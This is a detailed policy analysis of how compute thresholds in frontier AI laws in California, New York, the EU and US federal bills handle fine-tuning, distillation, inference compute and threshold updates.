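An aggregation rule covers companies that train a model together. It doesn't cover a company that builds on a model finished by an unrelated developer, which is how most AI products begin. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024. Nearly all such versions are harmless, but a developer can sometimes transfer much of an expensive model's ability to a new one with a small fraction of the compute used to train the original.

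### Three ways to reuse a model

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, selected dataset. The original developer has already done most of the training, so fine-tuning usually takes little extra compute.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Each output is a worked answer, which is better training material than most ordinary text. Developers often start the student from an existing open model, so distillation and fine-tuning overlap. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can buy, and not its weights.

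Expansion adds new weights to a trained model and then trains the larger model. Part of the larger model is already trained, so it learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. A developer needs the original weights, so it can expand only its own models, open-weight models or models whose weights it has licensed.

In all three cases the original developer's compute produced much of the new model's ability, and the new developer spent little. The state laws handle this awkwardly because the New York State Senate text, like California's, counts the original run toward a modified model's total but defines a frontier developer by the computing power that developer has used or intends to use. A start-up that adds 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 therefore has a frontier model but probably isn't a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law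 Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

The same start-up faces a greater risk under the federal bill. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts compute regardless of who supplied it, which helps with joint training runs but could also make a ten-person company a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. Congress could prevent this by exempting modifications below a minimum size.

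### How much compute reuse saves

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning toward a compute threshold only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They wanted the smallest addition that reliably improves a model in general. In DeepMind's 2022 scaling experiments, the loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they took a 2 percent fall as the smallest improvement that one can be 95 percent sure is real. If loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute, a 2 percent fall requires multiplying C by

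0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 that OpenAI's researchers found in 2020, the same calculation gives about 50 percent.

The bigger weakness is that the 15 percent line measures general improvement, while the frontier laws are about particular dangerous abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a study in which extra training using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks. Their line is a reasonable way to tell fine-tuning from disguised retraining, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

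Their estimate for distillation and similar techniques is a saving of up to about 10 times. It comes from a mixed set of results:

- Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and DistilBERT is 40 percent smaller.
- MiniMA took a fiftieth of its teacher's compute.
- Reinforcement-learning agents that learned from a trained agent matched it in roughly a tenth of the usual steps.

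Some of these figures measure a model's size and others its compute, and a smaller student may not have kept all of its teacher's abilities. In the paper's most relevant comparison, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary models with the same performance.

The estimate for expansion, a saving of 20 to 76 percent, comes from better-matched experiments, which compared expanded models with models of the same design trained from scratch. But the 76 percent comes from an image model. Expanding the language models that the paper names in this group saved 22 to 60 percent, and the largest of them, GPT-2 Medium, has only about 350 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a model with 400 billion. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that none of the experiments behind their estimates was designed to measure savings for a legal threshold.

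Newer results suggest that a student model can gain a narrow skill with very little computation. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions that a Google model had answered step by step. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed, that is about 10^19 operations, a few millionths of the computation used to train the original model. When made to spend longer on each answer, the student beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. The original model was already good at mathematics, so the 1,000 examples probably drew out an existing ability more than they created a new one.

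Chinese laboratories have done something similar. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

These findings make it hard for a law to lower the threshold by a single factor. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the American threshold to 10^25 operations for students and to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25, for expanded models. If distillation actually reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, a threshold of 10^25 would cover students that are only as capable as a model trained from scratch with 2.5 × 10^25 operations. For narrow skills, the 10^25 threshold is about a million times too high.

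### Clauses that lawmakers have tried

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. In the July 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so any run that met the compute threshold would at first have met the cost requirement too. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of a run at the threshold would fall to $10 million around the autumn of 2026, and the cost requirement would then have begun to exempt such runs.

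Below that line, SB 1047 left the original developer responsible. It classed a lightly modified copy as a "covered model derivative" and required the original developer to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm from derivatives as well as the model itself. This spared small firms that adapt models, but it was hard on open developers, who can't supervise copies that other people have downloaded.

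Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties for documentation and training data then cover only what it changed. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk.

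The table gives the number of operations a modifier can add before each rule applies to it.

| Compute behind the original model | 15 percent line (with a 10^26 threshold) | SB 1047 | One-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25, when the total reaches 10^26 | No limit | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |

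SB 1047 had no limit in the first row because its fine-tuning clause applied only when the starting model was already covered. A company could have expanded or retrained a model of 6 × 10^25 operations well past 10^26 without triggering the clause. The European threshold instead becomes looser as models grow. In the last row, a modifier could use nearly twice the compute of the American frontier threshold, about $140 million at the 2024 price, without becoming a provider. A drafter could fix both problems by setting the threshold at a third of the original compute or 3 × 10^25 operations, whichever is lower, for any starting model above 10^25.

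Neither clause covers distillation in much detail. Pistillo and Villalobos think SB 1047's term for derivatives might have included student models, but it applied to "a copy of a covered model", and a student with its own weights isn't a copy. Under the European guidelines, training a new student doesn't count as modifying the teacher, but the operations used to generate the student's private training data count toward its training compute.

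New York's original RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model if its developer made it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute, as Gluck notes. But the act placed duties only on large developers, those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause mainly affected the cheaper models that big labs distill from their own flagships.

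New York removed the clause in March 2026, when it replaced the whole article with one based on SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul had opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's, and MultiState says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The trade press also reported pressure from the technology industry.

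None of these accounts gives a reason specific to distillation. The clause most likely disappeared because California's text had no equivalent, but Hochul's complaint about specificity does apply to it. According to the National Law Review's summary, RAISE treated distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities", which leaves open how similar the two must be and on which tests.

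### A student trained for $5 million

Suppose a start-up has $5 million for compute and wants to distill the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example, which took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the teacher's total. The start-up collects 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers to train a student model. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the answers take about 8 × 10^21 operations. Even the European rule that counts synthetic data would add only about 0.1 percent to the student's total.

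The start-up has no duties under any of the American laws. Its student falls below the European threshold of 10^25, so the start-up has only the basic duties for general-purpose models unless the Commission designates the student. The student would also fall below the lower threshold of 10^25 that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for students in the United States.

If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10, the student matches a model trained from scratch with 7 × 10^25 operations; if the factor is 2.5, it matches one trained with about 1.8 × 10^25. How dangerous the student is depends on what the start-up asked the teacher. Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities, as AsiaOne notes, but it can preserve selected skills. A student trained on programming answers may become good at finding software flaws and learn little about biology. A well-guarded teacher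 also refuses the most dangerous questions, which keeps those answers out of the training data. But the student may not learn to refuse, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier system's abilities without its safeguards.

A lab can use the same technique on its own models. It could train a teacher with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it private and sell only a student trained with 5 × 10^25. The lab would still be a frontier developer and have to report incidents, and if it were large it would also need a safety framework. But SB 53 and RAISE require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a frontier model, and the student isn't one. The lab could sell a very capable product for years without publishing a report on it, which New York's old clause would have prevented.

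### Four rules for distilled models

| Rule | What a small firm could know | Harmless models it catches | If the teacher's developer didn't consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher's compute to the student's | Which teacher it used, but often not the teacher's compute | Very many, unless the rule has a floor | Applies, but the firm has a reason to hide its source |
| Test whether the student matches a covered model | Nothing certain until after training | Few, if the tests target dangerous abilities | Applies in full |
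| Put the duty on the teacher's developer | Nothing needed | None | The developer can only watch for copying |
| Require registration only | Everything on the form | Many, at a small cost each | Registering would mean admitting the breach |

**Adding the teacher's compute** to the student's is the simplest rule to state. Any student of a 10^26 model would then be a frontier model, as Pistillo and Villalobos propose in their other remedy for distillation. A regulator could publish a list of covered models so that developers know which teachers count. New York's new office must already publish the names of the large frontier developers that file with it, so adding their models would be a small step.

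Over-inclusion is the harder problem. A shop that trains a small model to sort customer emails, using 2,000 examples written by a frontier model, would count as a frontier developer. So might anyone who trains on web pages, because AI now writes many of them. A cost floor helps, though it exempts larger student models as compute gets cheaper. Covering only models whose training data contains a minimum share of deliberately collected outputs would exclude those trained on ordinary web pages.

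This rule works well when the teacher and student models belong to the same company or its affiliates, because the developer knows both figures and nobody has to prove where the data came from. A drafter could treat a lab's own student models, above a modest size, as versions of the frontier model.

**Testing whether the student matches a covered model** addresses the actual concern. The test doesn't depend on how the developer made the student, so it covers distillation, with or without permission, as well as better training methods. An early draft of SB 1047, dated May 2024, used a version of this test. It covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The sponsors later replaced this test with fixed numbers.

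But as with any capability test, the start-up would learn whether its model is covered only after training it. By The Future Society's estimates, the evaluations would also cost more than a tenth of the start-up's compute budget. A benchmark fixed in 2024 would eventually cover nearly every new model. If a public body ran the tests and measured only dangerous abilities, the rule would cost small firms much less and cover fewer harmless models.

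**Putting the duty on the teacher's developer** spares small firms, and large labs can afford it. It works reasonably well when the student's developer is a paying customer, since the lab can see what the customer requests and set conditions, but badly when the teacher is an open model that anyone can run in private. If a firm copies a model without consent, it would be unfair to hold the lab responsible for the student's behavior, because the lab is the victim. The duty could reasonably extend to precautions such as verifying bulk customers and reporting large copying campaigns.

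The evidence suggests these precautions will fail in some cases. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described an Anthropic report on three Chinese firms that used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. The average was about 670 per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach. A strict duty would also give the labs a respectable reason to refuse service to future competitors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already restrict using their outputs to build competing models.

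**Registration** would require a student's developer to file a page stating the teacher, the compute used and whether it will publish the weights. An hour's work is trivial for a company that has spent $5 million on training, but it would add up if the rule covered all 80,000 Llama variants. Setting the floor in compute avoids that. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations by the end of 2024. The number has surely grown since, but it should still be manageable. A firm that broke its supplier's terms won't want to say so, but the regulator could keep the teacher's name confidential and promise not to share it in a contract dispute.

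The best combination is probably to require registration for students above 10^24 operations, then publicly fund tests of the ones that look most capable. If a student matched a covered model on dangerous abilities, its developer would owe a transparency report and incident reports, and would owe the heavier duties only if it also met the financial tests. This still misses models like the Stanford one, which took about 10^19 operations. A compute floor low enough to include that model would also include almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

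### Students trained abroad

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, so the 10 billion tokens in the example above is a realistic amount. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials had warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

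China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also object that the advisory offered no evidence. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials in Chengdu said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

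The two governments disagree more about how the companies got access than about distillation itself. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory accepts distillation as legitimate and useful in research. The stronger American complaint is about the fraudulent accounts and the evasion of defenses that Just Security describes, and arguing that distillation is legitimate in general doesn't answer it. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters, though neither gave a measurement. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

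A size-based law in one country can do little about any of this. The student models fall below the compute threshold, and Chinese developers may fall below the revenue threshold. City & State pointed out that the compute-cost test New York dropped would have covered companies in countries like China, where companies generally have lower revenue. Restoring the distillation clause wouldn't help much, because New York's attorney general would have to prove what a laboratory in Hangzhou had trained on and then collect a penalty from a company that might own nothing in the state.

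A strict domestic rule could make things slightly worse. An American start-up would have to register a model it distilled with permission but not a comparable Chinese student model it downloaded, so some start-ups would choose to download.

Federal proposals target the copying itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but says its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. Just Security has published a case for trade restrictions followed by sanctions. These proposals are a poor basis for a safety threshold, though they may be sensible answers to theft. A student model trained with its teacher's permission is exactly as capable as one trained without it, and companies can rewrite their terms at any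 time. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, reports that a White House memorandum on the subject also recognizes legitimate distillation, including for open models.

A domestic safety law can only impose duties on someone within its jurisdiction. New York's act already applies to frontier models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a drafter could require the first company that sells access to a foreign student model there to register it and let the regulator test it. A cloud provider could do this for a few popular models at little cost. But it might drop less popular ones to avoid the paperwork, and the rule would not cover anyone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

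## Keeping thresholds current as training gets cheaper

Distillation lets a developer match an earlier model's ability with far less compute. Training methods also improve every year for all developers, and chips get cheaper. If a statute fixes a compute threshold, more developers will therefore be able to afford training runs above it, while models with a given dangerous ability will eventually need less compute than the threshold.

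The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe, Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to define which models companies had to report, and set 10^26 operations as the default until it did. The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois have since written the same number into statute.

### More models above the line

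At the end of 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and about 20 had passed the European threshold of 10^25. By late 2026 the leading models had used about 10^27 operations, ten times the 10^26 threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Epoch AI forecasts roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies that the count will nearly double every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning reached a similar result in 2025. They estimated that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence, and that 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25.

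Falling prices account for part of the growth. If prices follow the trend that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^26 operations will cost about $26 million in 2027 and $10 million in 2030. A well-funded start-up could pay for that with one funding round.

The forecasts could prove too high. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024 and then seems to have slowed, partly because developers were running short of good text. Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning has since offset part of the slowdown, and the state laws count that compute too.

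The burden grows more slowly than the number of covered models, because the duties fall on developers, who may each have several models. If 200 models came from 25 developers with eight each, and the heavier duties cost each developer $3 million a year, the total would be $75 million a year. The state laws would also exempt any developer with less than $500 million in revenue. Over-inclusion is therefore mainly a problem for the European rules, which have no revenue test.

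### Dangerous models below the line

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of g every year. An ability that once took T operations then takes

T / g^t

after t years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The table shows how much compute an ability that first took 10^26 operations would need later.

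| g | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow) | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 (central) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 5.3 (fast) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

On the central estimate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below even the European threshold. This estimate is very uncertain, since the slow and fast cases differ by a factor of 25 after three years.

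By the same arithmetic, a model trained today with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, would match one trained in 2023 with about 2.4 × 10^27, more than a hundred times the compute behind GPT-4.

The fall is steeper in dollars. Ord estimates that better methods and chips together cut the cost of training a model of GPT-4's level about fourfold a year. This agrees with the figures above, since a threefold yearly gain from methods times a 1.4-fold yearly gain in operations per dollar is about 4.2. At fourfold a year, an ability that cost $70 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1.1 million in 2027.

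These numbers are rough. The estimate of g covers the years up to 2023 and measures how well models predict text and do on general benchmarks. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to help with a biological weapon falls at the same rate. The formula also describes the best methods in use, and a small developer may be a year or two behind them because the leading labs no longer publish much about training. On the other hand, the estimate may understate how fast the required compute is falling, because it leaves out distillation and most of what developers have learned about reinforcement learning since 2023.

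### Compute spent on answers

A training threshold also ignores inference compute, which a developer or user spends each time a finished model answers. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best attempt. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

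If users spend 10,000 times the normal compute on each answer from a model trained with 10^24 operations, the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^26.8, because the four extra orders of magnitude count for 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos give ranges for this conversion instead of a single rate.

| Estimate | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
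|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10 times | About 5 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Pistillo and Villalobos expect the gains to stop after the second row for most tasks. They relied on a 2023 analysis, which predates models trained to reason at length. Ord argues that developers are quickly pushing this limit back, and points to a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the small o1-mini.

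Both papers consider counting inference toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any inference compute above the normal level into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request. If its developer raises that to 10^15, the model counts as one trained with 10^26. The example miscounts this rise as three factors of ten instead of four, but the method is still clear.

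Their main doubt about the loophole is that it may not pay. Extra inference makes every answer more expensive, so a company serving millions of customers would often do better to train a bigger model. This is a fair point about products, but it is weak for misuse because a single answer is still cheap. The figure of 10^11 operations is roughly what such a model needs to produce one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 operations, and using 10,000 times as much inference raises that to 10^18, which an H100 at half its peak speed performs in about 34 minutes. At $1.80 an hour, the answer costs about a dollar.

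Ord's deeper objection to counting inference is that whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how someone used it, whereas existing thresholds identify dangerous models. The same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer couldn't know before release whether the model would cross it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this loses much of the simplicity. Most leading developers now train their models this way, so the higher threshold would soon become irrelevant.

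More inference also reduces some dangers. Ord points out that anyone who steals the weights of a model that needs heavy inference, or downloads an open one, still has to pay for the inference. A cost of a dollar per answer won't stop someone with a single question, but it would matter to someone who wanted to run thousands of copies for months in a hacking campaign.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. The state laws, which the paper doesn't compare, also count only training in their definitions. They do require reports of incidents involving models in use, but inference can't bring a developer within their scope.

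Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling inference, such as checking who a cloud customer is, and found that companies already sell the underlying technology for fifteen of them. The ratings apply only if the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because inference involves many small requests rather than a few large runs.

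For now, drafters can address inference better through testing than through thresholds. A law that already requires a developer to evaluate its model could also require it to use as much compute on each test question as a determined user could pay for. At a dollar an answer, a thousand questions would cost $1,000. This would not help with models below the threshold, which remain the harder problem.

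### Which way the line should move

Most proposals for keeping a threshold current assume it is clear whether to raise or lower it. Toner and Fist distinguish between tracking the cutting edge and tracking a fixed level of danger. The first goal would now raise the threshold to about 10^27 operations, while the second would lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24, about 270 times lower.

Section 22757.14 of California's statute, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in full, calls for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." A department that took this literally would recommend raising the threshold. But the act exists to reduce catastrophic risk, and its findings include a warning that models behind the frontier may come to pose it. A drafter should settle this conflict in the text, because an agency told only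 to "update" the threshold can justify either raising or lowering it.

The conflict is easier to resolve if the law has more than one threshold. A low compute threshold that falls over time can trigger inexpensive duties, such as reporting incidents, while financial thresholds that rise over time determine which developers must write frameworks and hire auditors.

### Ways to update a threshold

A method for updating thresholds should be fast, make clear to developers whether the obligations apply to them, and resist capture, meaning control of a regulator by the firms it regulates. No method in use or under discussion does all three.

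| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly recommendation to the legislature (California) | Slow, at least a year | High | Firms can lobby the department, then the legislature |
| Regulation by an agency, with a legislative veto (EU delegated acts) | Several months | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Presumption that a developer can contest, plus designation (EU) | Weeks or months per case | Low near the line | Moderate, as firms argue their own cases |
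| Power to raise only (FRONTIER Act) | Fast for relief, slow for wider coverage | High for small firms | High, because every change favors industry |
| Inflation indexing | Automatic | High | Very low |
| Line relative to the largest known run | Automatic | Low | High, as the leader moves the line |

**California's recommendation.** The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and comments for it closed on 1 June 2026. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official listing, showed no report filed as of early August. Even a report delivered on time would not change the law without a bill, which would normally pass in the autumn of 2027 and take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by another factor of three.

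The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the act. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, California would face pressure to follow, even if the department preferred a different one.

Successive California bills have given state officials less power to update thresholds. The vetoed SB 1047 would have had the state's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds from 2027. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final act leaves both the compute threshold and the definition to the legislature.

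Legislators raised the revenue threshold and removed the audit to meet opponents' objections, and they dropped the attorney general's power to redraw the definitions during the same negotiations, probably as part of the same bargain. There is also a decent argument for dropping it, because the attorney general brings the penalty cases under SB 53 and could otherwise decide how far its own power reaches. Companies also prefer a threshold that only a statute can change, since they will see a bill coming. But this means nobody in the state can correct the threshold quickly, even if everyone agrees that it is wrong.

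To help keep thresholds current, LawAI had recommended a clause stating the law's purpose, regular reviews, and a capable body in charge of updates, with enough information and expertise to do the job. California's SB 53 includes regular reviews and something like a purpose clause. But the body in charge can only advise, and the act gives it no new power to collect compute figures from developers.

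Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, as methods and hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than passing a new law. But the Commission has a weak incentive to use this power, because industry complains if it lowers the threshold and safety groups complain if it raises it. The threshold is still 10^25.

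The presumption and the power to designate smaller models make an outdated threshold less harmful, because the Commission can correct the result for a single model without changing the threshold. But this works only while few models are in dispute. If Kumar and Manning are right, there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the providers of a tenth of them contested their status, the Commission would have to study 10 to 31 models, each with its own technical file.

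The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers, because no future official could bring them under the law without a vote in Congress. It also suits the bill's financial tests, which measure ability to pay and should rise as the industry grows. For the compute threshold, however, the power can correct only over-inclusion, which is less serious than under-inclusion. Officials could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, and because the bill would override the state laws, a lower threshold would have to wait for Congress.

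**Inflation indexing.** If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a fixed $500 million revenue threshold will be worth only about $372 million in today's money after ten years. Indexing would preserve its value by raising it to about $672 million. A drafter can add indexing in one sentence, and it relies on a published figure that no AI company can influence. But it doesn't achieve much in an industry where a successful lab's revenue can triple in a year.

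Estimates of g are too uncertain for a law to index compute in the same way, by lowering the threshold each year according to an official estimate. After three years, a government that adopted the slow figure would have a threshold 25 times higher than one that adopted the fast figure. Companies would also fight over the estimate as hard as they now fight over the threshold.

A law could set its threshold relative to the largest known training run, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning found that such a threshold would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload stable. But it has two serious faults. Developers rarely publish their compute, so whether a company was covered would depend on a figure its rival keeps secret. One very large run could also free all other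 developers from their duties. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor with a model of 3 × 10^26 would lose its duties although its model hadn't changed.

The relative line also stops covering dangerous models soonest. If the largest run grew fivefold a year for three years from 10^27, the line would reach 1.25 × 10^28. Over the same period, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 model would fall to 3.7 × 10^24, more than 3,000 times below the line. A relative line makes sense only for an extra tier that covers the leading developers, on top of a fixed minimum.

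Several of these methods would work better together than any one would alone. The statute could index the dollar thresholds to inflation and let an agency raise or lower the compute threshold once a year, by no more than a factor of three, after publishing its reasons and evidence. The central estimate of a year's progress is about a factor of three, so the agency could keep pace without being able to transform the law in one step. The legislature could veto any change, and the agency could designate individual models in the meantime.

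Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a lower threshold should apply only to runs that begin at least six months after the agency announces it. For models already on the market, the lower threshold should trigger only incident reporting, since it is too late to test them before release.

### The dispute over 10^25

Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed the news on 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Politico published the text. The next day, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon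 Valley," but thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if it applied only to true frontier companies.

Sacks repeated the criticism on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, he objected that a threshold about 100 times below the leading models would impose costs on smaller developers that richer laboratories could absorb more easily.

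A fixed threshold based on compute alone will cover smaller developers as training gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and would cost around $3.6 million in 2026. Any start-up with a decent funding round could cross that threshold, so a bill that required audits of everyone above it would be a bad bill.

The June framework behind the draft also has a financial test. Anthropic (2026) recommended covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft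 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the draft carries over the framework's coverage test, a start-up that trains a model for $3.6 million and has little revenue would not be covered.

Some start-ups would still fall in the heavier tier. The lab described earlier, which spent $1.5 billion in a year and took in $10 million, is outside that tier in every current American law but would be inside Anthropic's. Before the October dispute, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED about a similar $500 million revenue test that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." WIRED's article said a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. It may be rare for a start-up to meet such a threshold, and one that spends $1 billion a year can afford an auditor.

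The word "eventually" is the strongest part of Sacks's argument. Even if the $500 million threshold is indexed to inflation, more companies will cross it as the industry grows. A start-up whose AI revenue triples every year from $20 million would cross it in just under three years. But it would be a large company by then, and revenue tests are meant to identify large companies.

Sacks and Anthropic were also answering different questions. Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier, and it isn't, since the leaders are at 10^27. Anthropic based its number on how much compute it believes a dangerous model takes to train. It wrote that this amount may fall further, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense. On the central estimate of g, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 matches one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023. A threshold of 10^25 today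 therefore still exempts more capable models than the 10^26 threshold did when the Biden administration chose it.

Small developers might end up with fewer duties under the draft than they have now. The framework has no lighter tier, so a developer that doesn't meet the financial test wouldn't even have to report incidents. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the draft kept the framework's coverage test, a start-up with little money and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would lose the basic duties it has in California, and no federal ones would replace them.

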